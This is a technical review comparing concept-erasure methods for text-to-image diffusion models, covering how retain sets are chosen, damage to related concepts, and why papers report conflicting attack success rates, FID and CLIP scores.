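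The retain set is hard to choose because the size of a squared penalty doesn't distinguish related concepts worth keeping from synonyms that should be erased. It is large for both. Suppose that erasing "garbage truck" shifts one coordinate of the model's prediction by 0.5 for "bus" and by 0.01 for "piano". They add 0.25 and 0.0001 to the penalty, so "piano" has almost no influence on training. For "bin lorry", another name for the same vehicle, the shift might be 0.8 and the penalty 0.64. That prompt would have the most influence of the three, and it would push the model to generate garbage trucks again.

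Prompts far from the erased concept still help when erasure degrades all of a model's images. Zhang and colleagues used a list of everyday objects to reverse most of the damage to FID from adversarial training on the denoiser. They say the list is meant to preserve image generation in general, not to teach the model particular objects. This is consistent with tests by Wang and colleagues, in which AdvUnlearn kept nearly all unrelated concepts but lost many related ones.

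### Object names, with and without a filter

AdvUnlearn's 243 default prompts take their object names from COCO. A language model such as GPT-4 removes prompts that might produce the erased concept. If that concept is an object, the model checks for its name and synonyms. Nudity can appear in images whose prompts never mention it, so the model is instructed to remove any prompt likely to lead to sensitive images, such as one that emphasises attractive clothing or a particular body part.

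Zhang and colleagues tested this choice for erasing nudity, using names from either COCO or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four retain sets had the same number of prompts. The base model has an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 31.1.

| Source of names | Filter | ASR (%) | Successful attacks out of 142 | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41 | 73 | 19.09 | 30.1 |
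| ImageNet | yes | 45.07 | 64 | 19.10 | 29.9 |
| COCO | no | 38.03 | 54 | 18.85 | 29.3 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13 | 30 | 19.34 | 29.0 |

The filter prevented nine attacks with ImageNet names and 24 with COCO names. FID stayed within half a point throughout, so the choice of names mainly affected robustness. It also affected prompt fidelity somewhat, since the most robust model lost 2.1 CLIP points and the least robust lost 1.0.

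The filtered COCO set looks like a real improvement and doesn't seem to erase more simply because it protects less, although each figure seems to come from a single run. When Zhang and colleagues kept this set but raised the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.7 in the earlier test, the CLIP score rose to 30.0 and 52 attacks succeeded. With the filtered ImageNet set, the CLIP score was almost the same, 29.9, but 64 attacks succeeded. The unfiltered COCO set did worse on both measures than the filtered COCO set at the higher weight.

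The paper doesn't list the names that the filter removed or explain why ImageNet names led to weaker erasure. "Person" is a COCO category, and the filter may have removed it. That would explain the large gain in robustness, since penalizing changes to the model's output for "a photo of a person" also preserves much of its ability to depict bodies. It would also explain why filtering slightly worsened both image scores, because many COCO captions mention people.

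### Training on COCO names and testing on COCO captions

AdvUnlearn uses COCO object names in its retain prompts, and the usual test computes FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions. Training that protects "dog" and "bus" might preserve captions about dogs and buses better than other prompts, in which case the test would understate the damage from erasure.

The ablation shows no sign that training on COCO object names helps much on COCO captions. COCO names gave an FID 0.24 lower than ImageNet names without the filter and 0.24 higher with it. Their CLIP score was lower both times, by 0.8 and 0.9 points. A large benefit should have lowered the FID and raised the CLIP score in both cases.

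The overlap could still give the COCO models a smaller advantage. These models are also harder to attack, and more thorough erasure usually lowers the CLIP score, which could cancel out the benefit. One could test for the effect by training on half of the COCO categories, then comparing scores on captions about those objects with scores on captions about the other half.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the protection extends beyond the retain set, citing good images for prompts about a toilet, Picasso and a cassette player. The toilet is weak evidence because it is a COCO category, so either the filter removed it or the retain set contains it. COCO's standard list has only 80 object categories, so many of the 243 prompts must have come from somewhere else.

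### Asking a language model for neighbours

S-GRACE uses a language model to generate its 16 anchor phrases instead of filtering a ready-made list. The phrases are meant to be close to the erased concept without including it, and the result depends on how well the language model judges that closeness.

When Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, the ASR for nudity rose from 12.68% to 23.94%, or from 18 successful attacks to 34. FID rose only from 15.01 to 15.26 and the CLIP score fell only from 29.44 to 29.37, so the loss was again almost entirely in robustness. Perhaps some of Llama's keywords were too close to nudity, but the comparison doesn't show which ones mattered.

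The ASR nearly doubled, although Yin and colleagues call the decrease in robustness slight. AdvUnlearn also has a lower ASR under the same attack, at 21.13%, although they say that the Llama version is still more robust than the other methods they tested. The ablation uses only one list from each language model. GPT-4 can give a different answer each time, so a team repeating the experiment might get different anchors and a different ASR.

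Anchors very close to an erased concept don't always bring it back. For composite concepts, such as Mickey Mouse in front of Cinderella Castle, Yin and colleagues changed the request so that S-GRACE would preserve the individual parts while erasing the combination, and the ASR still fell to zero. Composites are an easier case, though, because neither part alone is the erased scene.

*CRCE* handles synonyms more directly by keeping a list of other expressions for the target, which it erases, and a list of related concepts, which it retains. Each entry has a certainty score, and replacing these scores with random or equal ones made the results much worse. Using the same loss, the paper also compared three ways of choosing prompts. Sampling from a sphere around the target in CLIP's vector space did worst, a fixed pair of lists did better, and drawing new prompts from the lists at every step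 did best. The paper attributes the last gain to wider coverage, since a fixed list keeps training the model on the same narrow region.

### Searching for the concepts that erasure harms most

A language model can only predict which concepts erasure will damage. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* measured the damage by generating 200 images per concept with the base model and with the erased model and comparing their CLIP scores. Erasing "nudity" most damaged concepts such as "naked", "women" and "person", and erasing "garbage truck" most damaged "boat", "car" and "bus". Scores for neutral prompts such as "a photo", which earlier methods often retained, hardly changed.

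Retaining a single related word already helped. With "garbage truck" as the target, retaining "road" protected other concepts better than retaining an empty prompt, and "person" was similarly useful for nudity. The best results came from choosing a new concept at every training step:

$$c_a = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

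Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every concept except those on the erasure list, and $c_a$ is the concept in $\mathcal{R}$ for which the current model's prediction differs most from the frozen model's. The next training step penalises that difference. Adversarial training works the same way, but it searches for prompts to block instead of damage to repair.

Checking every concept at every step would take too long. Searching freely through the space of text vectors was faster, but it soon led to vectors that produced plain backgrounds in the colour of the erased object. The published method therefore gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, raises the weights of words for which the model's predictions have changed most, and uses the weights to pick one word to protect.

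The paper tested the method by erasing five of ten object classes at once, using four different sets of five. The table shows how often an image classifier's top choice missed the erased classes and how often it matched the other five. CA (Concept Ablation) is an ordinary erasure method that replaces the target with a broader concept.

| Method | Erased classes absent (%) | Other classes kept (%) |
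|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| UCE | 100 | 23.4 |
| ESD | 95.5 | 41.2 |
| CA | 98.4 | 44.2 |
| Search for the most harmed concept | 98.6 | 55.2 |

The method kept 11 points more than CA and erased about as well. Results varied by about 10 points between the four sets of classes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. For nudity, the method left exposed body parts in 3.64% of images from 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 5.32% for ESD, and had a better FID (15.52 against 17.14). For painters, UCE kept other artists' styles closer to the original images than the method did and had a slightly higher CLIP score on them (30.89 against 30.13), but it erased the target artists less thoroughly.

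All these tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether protecting the most harmed concepts makes a model easier to attack. It might, because the formula excludes only the phrases on the erasure list. When the target was "nudity", "naked" was among the concepts that changed most, so the search may select it for protection unless it is also on the list. AdvUnlearn's filter is designed to prevent this, and an obvious experiment would be to combine it with the search.

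The choice of retained concepts also seems to affect which parts of an erased concept survive. After nudity erasure, the model mostly stopped drawing the more sensitive body parts but still drew feet, which the detector counts as an exposed body part. The paper suggests that protecting words such as "person" also protected feet. In CLIP's vector space, "feet" is closer to "person" (similarity 0.57) than "female breast" is (0.49).

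### Retaining the rest of the vocabulary

PARSE retains every word in the vocabulary that it doesn't erase, rather than a short list. Saha and colleagues object to fixed lists from people, language models or CLIP similarity because such lists ignore how a word steers the denoiser. PARSE ranks words by that effect, then checks sample images to avoid erasing harmless words that have a similar effect to the target. When the target is "apple", for example, "fruit" steers the denoiser in a similar way, but many of its sample images contain no apples, so PARSE keeps it.

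Switching off both PARSE's ranking and its image check raised the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk from 5.41% to 60% and FID from 14.24 to 15.35. Switching off only the image check raised ASR to 18% and FID to 15.05. The worse FID makes sense, because without the check PARSE also erases harmless words such as "fruit". The higher ASR is harder to explain, since a longer erasure list should leave less for an attack to recover. Any word removed from the erasure list goes on the retain list, and vice versa, so this ablation can't separate the benefit of retaining the right words from the benefit of erasing the right ones.

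Overlap between training and testing is a bigger concern here than with AdvUnlearn. Besides the COCO test, Saha and colleagues compare methods on the concepts that PARSE retrieved for retention. PARSE was built to protect those concepts, and the competing methods did not use that list, so PARSE's better scores on them are weak evidence that it would also protect other prompts better.

### Size and variety

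Published retain sets range from 16 phrases to about 40,000 words, but the methods that use them differ in too many other ways for their results to show the effect of size. The AdvUnlearn ablation kept the number of prompts constant. *CRCE* varied it and found that a moderate number works well. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a benchmark of the damage that erasure does to other concepts, leaves open which retain set is best.

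There is a little more evidence on prompt variety. Ko, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, noticed that SalUn's retain set consists of images generated from a single prompt. They suspected that the model overfits to these images and follows other prompts less well. In their tests, the model from which SalUn had erased nudity scored 30.5 for prompt fidelity, compared with 35.2 for the base model.

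In their alternative, a language model writes varied prompts that include the target. A second set repeats these prompts with every reference to the target removed, so "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh" would become "a wheat field". The base model generates images for both sets, 800 to forget and 800 to retain. The retained prompts therefore cover the settings in which the target tends to appear. This can fail for nudity, because the base model may still draw people without clothes when the prompt doesn't mention nudity.

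Ko and colleagues' nudity model scored 35.0, only 0.2 points below the base model, while ESD scored 32.9. Variety in the retain set can't explain the whole gap, because their method also changes the training step. When the erasing and retaining gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. The scores also measure only prompt fidelity, so they don't show whether variety makes attacks easier or harder.

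They also tested a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The retain set had 450 images, 50 from each of the nine classes to keep, and this even coverage preserved those classes better than choosing the images most similar to the erased class. This result and the evidence for retaining the most harmed concepts can both hold. With only nine other classes, even coverage already includes the close neighbours, whereas a few hundred prompts can't cover everything that Stable Diffusion draws. The search in the previous method also selects words by how much their predictions have changed, which is a measure of harm rather than similarity.

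### Using no retained prompts

*AEGIS* argues against using any retain set. The base model learned from so many varied images that a small set can't represent everything worth keeping, and the results depend heavily on the choice of set. Retained prompts may also contain traces of the erased concept and let the model relearn it.

To test this, the paper replaced its weight penalty with retained COCO object data, following AdvUnlearn. The results are for erasing nudity, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack.

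| What AEGIS holds in place | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for COCO objects | 9.93 | 18.15 | 29.5 |
| Original weights | 8.45 | 17.43 | 30.5 |

The weight penalty did better on all three measures, even though testing on COCO captions might have favored COCO data. The difference in ASR is only about two attacks out of 142, which is little evidence that the model relearned nudity from the retained data. The differences in FID and CLIP score are more convincing and support the paper's argument about coverage.

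One COCO set is a narrow basis for rejecting retained data in general. The same paper argues against retain sets because results are sensitive to the choice of set, but that sensitivity also means that a better set might have outperformed the weight penalty. Candidates include a varied set like Ko and colleagues', or one that changes during training to protect the most harmed concepts. Unlike a retain set, the weight penalty also gives a team no way to add protection for images it especially cares about, such as images of women, because it penalises a change of a given size equally wherever it occurs in the weights.

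## What damage do averages over ordinary prompts leave out?

The usual test averages FID and CLIP scores over COCO captions, few of which describe anything close to the erased concept, so damage to similar concepts barely affects the result. Erasing Van Gogh with AdvUnlearn hardly changes a model's COCO scores. But in a test that erased 15 painters one at a time, a classifier recognised the styles of similar painters in only 27% of AdvUnlearn's images, compared with 69% of the base model's. Some models score better than the base model after erasure, despite losing nearby concepts.

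### Erased models that score better than the base

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Forget-Me-Not, an ordinary erasure method, had an FID of 16.14 after erasing garbage trucks, compared with 16.70 for the base model. The S-GRACE setting with an FID of 11.98 also did better than its base model, which scored 14.05. As with ESD-u, neither result means erasure improved the model, because FID measures distance to real photographs, not to the base model's images.

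Two models with similar FIDs against the same photographs can still differ widely from each other. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model's FID is 16.70 and that of Forget-Me-Not's model is 16.14. The square root of FID behaves like a distance, so the models are about 4.09 and 4.02 from the photographs. By the triangle inequality, they could be anywhere from 0.07 to 8.1 apart, with the largest gap if they lie on opposite sides of the photographs. Squaring these limits gives an FID between the two models' images of anything from almost 0 to about 66.

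In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 with seven methods, generated images for 30,000 COCO captions, and computed FID against both the COCO photographs and the base model's images. The table gives the averages for five of the methods.

| Method | FID to photographs | FID to base model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.20 | 0 |
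| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |
| CA | 13.57 | 3.20 |
| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
| ESD | 14.17 | 4.48 |
| Receler | 14.99 | 4.87 |

MACE looks almost harmless by the usual FID, but it changed the model's output more than CA, UCE or ESD did. Receler, the only robust method in the benchmark, did worst of the five on both measures. Its FID for sexual and violent content was 2.7 points above the base model's. This is another reason to doubt the rise of only 0.05 that Yin and colleagues copied for nudity.

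### How ruined images disappear in an average

Suppose erasure ruins the images for one caption in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged. The base model's CLIP score averages about 31, and a ruined image still scores about 16, judging by the failed versions of S-GRACE. The average would therefore fall by 1% of 15, or 0.15 points, from 31.00 to 30.85. In a test with 10,000 captions, 100 images would be ruined, and the drop would equal the one reported for CPE, which is among the smallest losses in the nudity comparison.

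The average drops even less if the model draws something plausible but wrong. If it draws an ordinary lorry instead of a tow truck and the image loses 5 points rather than 15, the average falls by only 0.05.

FID can even improve when erasure ruins some images. In the earlier one-number example, the photographs had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the base model's images had a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2, which gave a distance of 2. If erasure shifts 1% of the images upwards by 5, the mean rises to 11.05 and the standard deviation to about 2.06. The distance becomes 1.05² + (3 − 2.06)² ≈ 1.98. It falls because the ruined images make the set more varied, which brings it closer to the variety of the real photographs.

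### Concepts close to the erased one

In the PARSE paper, Saha and colleagues erased "garbage truck" and then asked each model for a close-up photo of a tow truck. Several earlier methods failed to produce one, although six of the eight methods in the paper's main comparison had an FID within 0.75 of the base model's. After the team erased Van Gogh, many models did badly on a street scene in the style of Kelly McKernan, another artist. These are single pictures from the team that built PARSE, which passes both tests, so they don't show how common such failures are.

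*Erasing More Than Intended?* introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that pairs each erased concept with similar ones that the model should keep. The team erased the targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP as a classifier to check whether the requested concept appeared. The table shows the percentage of images in which it did. The last column covers concepts that people often mention together with the erased one, such as the moon after erasing the sun.

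| Method | Similar objects | Similar painters | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

For similar objects, the two robust methods did about as much damage as ESD. AdvUnlearn's score is 76% of the base model's, close to the 71.5% of related concepts that it kept in Wang and colleagues' tests. For painters, the robust methods did far more damage than ESD. COCO captions describe photographs and almost never involve a painter's style, so we can learn little about other painters from the small losses reported for erasing Van Gogh. CLIP is an imperfect measure of style, and the test has only about two similar painters per target, but a fall from 69% to 27% is too large to be noise.

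Receler erased "cat" more thoroughly than AdvUnlearn but did more damage to related animals. After Receler, CLIP recognised a kitten in only 2% of the images that should have shown one, which is what robust erasure should achieve. But the rate for lynxes also fell, from 94% to 12%, and the rate for tigers from 100% to 27%. AdvUnlearn kept tigers at 99% and lynxes at 74%, but it also left kittens at 87%. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% with every method. A COCO average would miss most of the harm to lynxes and tigers, because COCO's object categories include cats but neither of those animals.

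Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report heavier losses. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 COCO objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". On prompts the models should still have handled, the base model drew the right thing 92.2% of the time, UCE 66.9%, RECE 57.6%, AdvUnlearn 54.9% and ESD 53.9%. The losses were worst for concepts close to the erased one. After erasing "blue couch", for example, all six methods tested could no longer draw a blue chair.

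AdvUnlearn again did no more damage than ESD and erased more thoroughly. The size of the losses is harder to accept, because UCE kept 99.3% of unrelated objects in Wang and colleagues' tests. The unusual prompts may explain part of the gap, since an edit that suppresses "red car" could also affect images from other prompts containing "red". The paper's limitations section also describes a study without fine-tuned models, although the results include ESD and AdvUnlearn, so those two rows deserve some caution.

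### Who chooses the neighbours?

The measured damage depends on which concepts the testers regard as close. EraseBench took its similar objects from a language model and checked them by hand, while SEE used COCO's categories. Moon and colleagues chose the 100 dictionary words with the highest CLIP similarity to each target, generated ten images of each word, and checked how many images matched it. For celebrity targets, the share that matched fell from 48% with the base model to 24% with MACE and 23% with Receler. MACE's FID in the same category was still slightly better than the base model's, at 12.98 compared with 13.20.

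A search by CLIP similarity found damaged concepts that a person would probably not have thought to check. After Receler erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the number of successful pictures out of ten fell from eight to one for bananas, from nine to one for lemons, and from ten to one for yellow birds. With MACE, the model still drew bananas some of the time, but in the wrong colour. Averaged over all categories, Receler kept more of the nearby words than ESD did (32% against 26%) and also erased the targets more thoroughly, so its robustness did not come with more damage here.

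CLIP has its own blind spots, and a list based on similarity can't reveal damage to concepts that seem unrelated. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) proposes erasing each concept in a set from a separate copy of the model, then using every copy to draw all the concepts. The resulting grid shows which erasures damage which concepts, without any assumption about which concepts will be damaged. In one example, erasing George W. Bush damaged images of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger. The method takes a lot of work, since a set of 50 concepts needs 50 separately edited models and 2,500 combinations of model and concept.

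Chatthee and colleagues use COCO to measure general preservation and test same-domain preservation separately. For the same-domain test, they compare the erased and base models' images of 50 other celebrities or 50 other artistic styles, with 25 images for each, and they withhold these names from every method during erasure. They conclude that existing methods can preserve general COCO content, but that preserving close peers, such as Will Smith after erasing Barack Obama, remains unsolved. They report the same-domain results only in charts.

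This kind of reporting is becoming more common, according to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

### Clothed people after nudity erasure

Robust methods most often target nudity, and the most obvious related concept is clothed people, yet the benchmarks hardly test it. SEE leaves out COCO's "person" category. Chatthee and colleagues report only general preservation for nudity, because they found no standard set of comparable concepts. EraseBench pairs "nudity" with the Venus de Milo and "bikini" with gymnastic clothing, but for these sensitive concepts it publishes only scores that combine erasure with preservation.

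The most direct evidence is again a set of images. Saha and colleagues prompted nudity-erased models with "A photo of a person" and "A portrait of a person", and report that many of them failed to generate a person at all. They don't give a failure rate.

In a related test, Moon and colleagues found that for the words closest to their sexual and violent targets, the base model succeeded 61% of the time, UCE 57%, Receler 33% and ESD 12%. These figures average over three targets, and the closest words may not refer to people, but they suggest that ESD can do more damage near such a target than a robust method does.

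COCO scores should reflect some of the damage to images of clothed people, because many COCO captions mention people. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn lost 2.04 CLIP points after erasing nudity. If a third of the captions mention people and the whole loss fell on those, they would lose about six points on average, or two fifths of the usable range of 15. The loss could just as well be spread evenly over all captions. Teams could find out which by comparing the scores for captions with and without people, using images they have already generated.

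### The harmless part of a prompt

A user may ask for an erased concept together with harmless things, such as Mickey Mouse on a bicycle in front of a bakery. The model should leave out Mickey Mouse and draw the rest. *Six-CD* (2024) tests this with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one omits the unwanted concept. The model generates an image from the prompt that includes the concept, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt that omits it. A high score means the harmless part of the scene survived.

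Moon and colleagues check the same thing using two models. A language model lists the other physical objects in each prompt, and a second model that can read images reports whether each one appears. Receler scored lowest of the seven methods, with 50% of the objects present, compared with 55% for ESD, 58% for UCE and 60% for CA. The base model scored only 56%, perhaps because it also had to fit the target into the picture, so its score isn't an upper limit.

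Erasure can also make another object take on the erased object's colour, size or material. The SEE benchmark tests this with prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". With the base model, the second object wrongly took on one of the first object's attributes 35% of the time. After erasure this happened 52% of the time with UCE, 57% with RECE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 61% with ESD. In one case, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, which a detector that checks only for birds would count as a success.

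### Distance from the base model's images

Comparing an erased model with the base model instead of with photographs removes the problem of erased models that seem to improve, and it can also change the ranking of robust methods. In the nudity tests by Chatthee and colleagues, STEREO had by far the highest CMMD, but DUO, also a robust method, scored 6.44, less than half of ESD's figure. DUO was at least as robust as STEREO under the CCE attack, with an ASR of 1% compared with 4%, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 47% of the time against DUO and 8% against STEREO. Chatthee and colleagues' own method had the lowest CMMD, at 1.43, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 83% of the time.

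CMMD compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't show whether a particular picture changed. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images made from the same prompt and starting noise, so it can show this. The table gives Saha and colleagues' results for erasing nudity. A lower LPIPS means that the model's images after erasure stayed closer to the base model's.

| Method | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
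|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.95 | 30.92 | 0.21 |
| RECE | 14.91 | 30.91 | 0.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.82 | 28.23 | 0.29 |
| STEREO | 16.71 | 29.87 | 0.23 |
| PARSE | 14.24 | 31.30 | 0.09 |

AdvUnlearn has a better FID than STEREO but a worse CLIP score and LPIPS. By LPIPS, STEREO is only slightly further from the base model than ESD, whereas its CMMD was ten times ESD's. The two measures respond to different changes, but a disagreement this large probably also reflects differences between the two teams' models. The PARSE figures need checking because, in the paper's additional comparisons, several earlier methods have the same ASR, FID and CLIP figures for Monet as for Van Gogh, and the same for parachutes as for garbage trucks.

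All measures of this kind also penalise harmless changes. For example, LPIPS rises when an erased model draws an equally good train from a different angle.

### Questions, artefacts and human judges

A question-based test can show which part of a prompt is missing from the image. A language model turns the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a tiger and whether it is on a rock, and a model that can read images answers them. The score is the share of correct answers. *Erasing More Than Intended?* used one such test, Gecko, on images from four erasures. For concepts the models should have kept, the base model scored 77.6, UCE 74.3, AdvUnlearn 68.6 and MACE 67.9.

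That puts UCE well ahead of AdvUnlearn, as the CLIP classifier did. But on questions about whether a similar-looking object was present, AdvUnlearn scored 83.1% and UCE 80.3%, compared with 89.0% for the base model. With so few erasures, the order of the two methods is uncertain.

An image can contain everything in the prompt and still look wrong, so the same paper used a model trained on human feedback to look for visible flaws such as misplaced limbs, with higher scores for cleaner images. Averaging its results for cat, goat, lock and goldfish gives 85.1 for the base model, 75.2 for UCE, 72.7 for MACE and 70.6 for AdvUnlearn. UCE lost about ten points even though it barely reduced the recognition of similar objects, so recognition tests evidently miss a good deal of damage to image quality.

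Moon and colleagues used 30,000 COCO captions to test seven methods with ImageReward, which predicts how people would judge an image for a given prompt. MACE had the best average FID but the lowest ImageReward score, −0.35, mainly because its models for sexual and violent content did very poorly. Receler scored 0.01, above ESD at −0.08 but below the base model at 0.17. UCE scored 0.19, so an erased model can beat the base model on this measure too.

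*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs several of these tests together. It combines FID and CLIP score with TIFA (another question-based test) and a retention score for any prompts the user supplies. A team could use the retention score to check images of clothed people directly. The software's 12 built-in erasure methods include AdvUnlearn but not STEREO, Receler or S-GRACE.

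Human ratings are rare. For EraseBench, 11 people each compared 50 pairs of images showing concepts that a model edited with UCE should have kept. Each pair had one image from the base model and one from the edited model. The raters preferred the base model's images for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them, but were closer to neutral on which image matched the prompt better. Nine other people judged AdvUnlearn's images and also mostly preferred the base model's. The ratings confirm that people can see the damage near an erased concept, but neither group compared UCE with AdvUnlearn, so they don't show which method does less damage.

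## Why does the same model get different scores in different papers?

Papers report different scores for the same erasure method because they score images differently, attack the model differently, or test a different model under the same name. The unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an FID of 16.70 in one paper and 14.05 in another. That gap of 2.65 is as large as the rise in FID that Zhang and colleagues report for AdvUnlearn after erasing nudity. Subtracting the base model's score removes only part of the difference, and two papers rank AdvUnlearn and STEREO in opposite orders.

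The table compares nudity results from three papers. The AdvUnlearn paper (Zhang et al.) and *AEGIS* used 10,000 COCO captions, while the S-GRACE paper (Yin et al.) used 30,000. Each cell gives the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk (in percent), then FID, then the CLIP score multiplied by 100.

| Model | AdvUnlearn paper | AEGIS paper | S-GRACE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 / 16.70 / 31.1 | 100 / 16.70 / 31.1 | 100 / 14.05 / 31.34 |
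| ESD | 73.24 / 18.18 / 30.2 | 73.24 / 18.18 / 30.2 | 80.00 / 14.36 / 30.12 |
| UCE | 79.58 / 17.10 / 30.9 | 79.58 / 17.10 / 30.9 | – |
| SalUn | 11.27 / 33.62 / 28.7 | 11.27 / 33.62 / 28.7 | – |
| RECE | – | 72.54 / 17.61 / 29.4 | 65.49 / 14.45 / 30.95 |
| Receler | – | 64.79 / 17.26 / 29.7 | 42.25 / 14.10 / 31.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 / 19.34 / 29.0 | 64.79 / 19.34 / 29.0 | 21.13 / 15.04 / 29.30 |
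| STEREO | – | 14.08 / 18.27 / 28.6 | 30.99 / 15.70 / 30.23 |

The first two columns agree to the last digit for ESD, UCE and SalUn, and for two methods left out of the table, Forget-Me-Not and SPM. Rerunning the test with new random noise would almost certainly have changed the second decimal of at least one FID, so *AEGIS* presumably copied these scores. Their agreement is not evidence that the test gives repeatable results.

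### Subtracting the base model's score

The next table shows each method's change from the base model. The 10,000-caption figures come from *AEGIS*, which reports the same image scores for AdvUnlearn as Zhang and colleagues do.

| Method | FID change, 10,000 captions | FID change, 30,000 captions | CLIP change, 10,000 captions | CLIP change, 30,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | +1.48 | +0.31 | −0.9 | −1.22 |
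| RECE | +0.91 | +0.40 | −1.7 | −0.39 |
| Receler | +0.56 | +0.05 | −1.4 | −0.32 |
| AdvUnlearn | +2.64 | +0.99 | −2.1 | −2.04 |
| STEREO | +1.57 | +1.65 | −2.5 | −1.11 |

No single correction factor could reconcile the results in *AEGIS* with those in the S-GRACE paper. AdvUnlearn lowers the CLIP score by about two points in both, but it raises FID by 2.64 in one and 0.99 in the other. STEREO's change in FID is similar between the two papers, but its change in CLIP score is very different. RECE and Receler lower the CLIP score more than four times as much in *AEGIS* as in the S-GRACE paper.

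Subtraction works better when two tests are alike. Yin et al. and Xiang et al., for example, used similar tests and measured closely matching changes.

### AdvUnlearn against STEREO

*AEGIS* and the S-GRACE paper by Yin and colleagues both compare AdvUnlearn with STEREO, and they rank the two methods in opposite order on ASR, FID and CLIP score. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) introduced STEREO, a two-stage method, in the paper of the same name. In *AEGIS*, STEREO has the better ASR (14.08% against 64.79%) and FID (18.27 against 19.34), while AdvUnlearn has a slightly better CLIP score. In the S-GRACE paper, AdvUnlearn has the better ASR (21.13% against 30.99%) and FID (15.04 against 15.70), while STEREO has the better CLIP score.

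Part of the explanation is that the AdvUnlearn row in *AEGIS* combines results from the denoiser and text-encoder versions of AdvUnlearn.

| AdvUnlearn row | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser version, original paper | 64.79 | 19.88 | not given |
| Text-encoder version, original paper | 21.13 | 19.34 | 29.0 |
| Row in *AEGIS* | 64.79 | 19.34 | 29.0 |

*AEGIS* states that all its baselines train the denoiser. The ASR in its row is consistent with denoiser training, but the FID and CLIP score are those of the text-encoder version. No model in the original paper has this combination of scores.

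Correcting the row narrows the disagreement, but STEREO still leads on both measures, so the combined row doesn't cause the reversal. Using the denoiser version throughout increases STEREO's lead in FID from 1.07 to 1.61 points. Using the text-encoder version, which Yin and colleagues compare, reduces its lead in ASR from 51 percentage points to seven.

The rest of the ASR reversal comes from STEREO's score. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO on 20 of 142 prompts in *AEGIS* and on 44 of 142 when Yin and colleagues ran the attack themselves. They copied AdvUnlearn's 21.13% from the original paper, so they compared their own new measurement of STEREO with an older one of AdvUnlearn.

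The FID reversal comes from AdvUnlearn, whose measured rise differs by 1.65 points between the papers. STEREO's rise hardly differs, and the small difference may arise because Yin and colleagues copied STEREO's FID of 15.70 from an earlier paper. *BARRIER*, which follows STEREO's own test setup, also reports 15.70 for STEREO and gives 14.13 for the base model, a rise of 1.57, the same as in *AEGIS*. A copied score should be compared with the base score from the test that produced it.

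Two other teams, Xiang and colleagues and Saha and colleagues, found the same pattern as the S-GRACE paper: AdvUnlearn raises FID less than STEREO but lowers the CLIP score more. *BARRIER*, however, reports nearly equal FIDs for the two methods, at 15.84 and 15.70.

It remains unclear whether AdvUnlearn or STEREO is more robust to UnlearnDiffAtk. *BARRIER* reports an ASR of 3.40% for AdvUnlearn and 4.21% for STEREO, both far below the other papers' figures. STEREO is consistently more robust to CCE, which succeeded against it about 4% to 6% of the time and against AdvUnlearn 39% to 68% of the time, depending on the team. Saha and colleagues likewise conclude that STEREO and their own PARSE are consistently more robust for nudity than the other methods they compared.

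### Copied and repeated figures

Copying results from earlier papers saves a lot of computing, but it can put results from different tests in one row. In the S-GRACE paper, the nudity attack rates for ESD and R.A.C.E. that are not marked as rerun are all whole percentages, such as 80.00% and 47.00%. A test on 142 prompts can give 79.58% or 80.28%, but not exactly 80%. Either the original test used a different number of prompts or someone rounded the results.

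The attack settings also differ for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk can add three tokens to a prompt about an object in the AdvUnlearn paper and five in the S-GRACE paper. The S-GRACE paper's attack success rates for AdvUnlearn on church (6%) and parachute (14%) match the original three-token results and are not marked as reruns. If they were copied, AdvUnlearn faced a more limited attack than S-GRACE did, and the table would understate S-GRACE's advantage. However, the rates for garbage truck (2%) and tench (8%) are also unmarked, and they differ from the original 8% and 4%.

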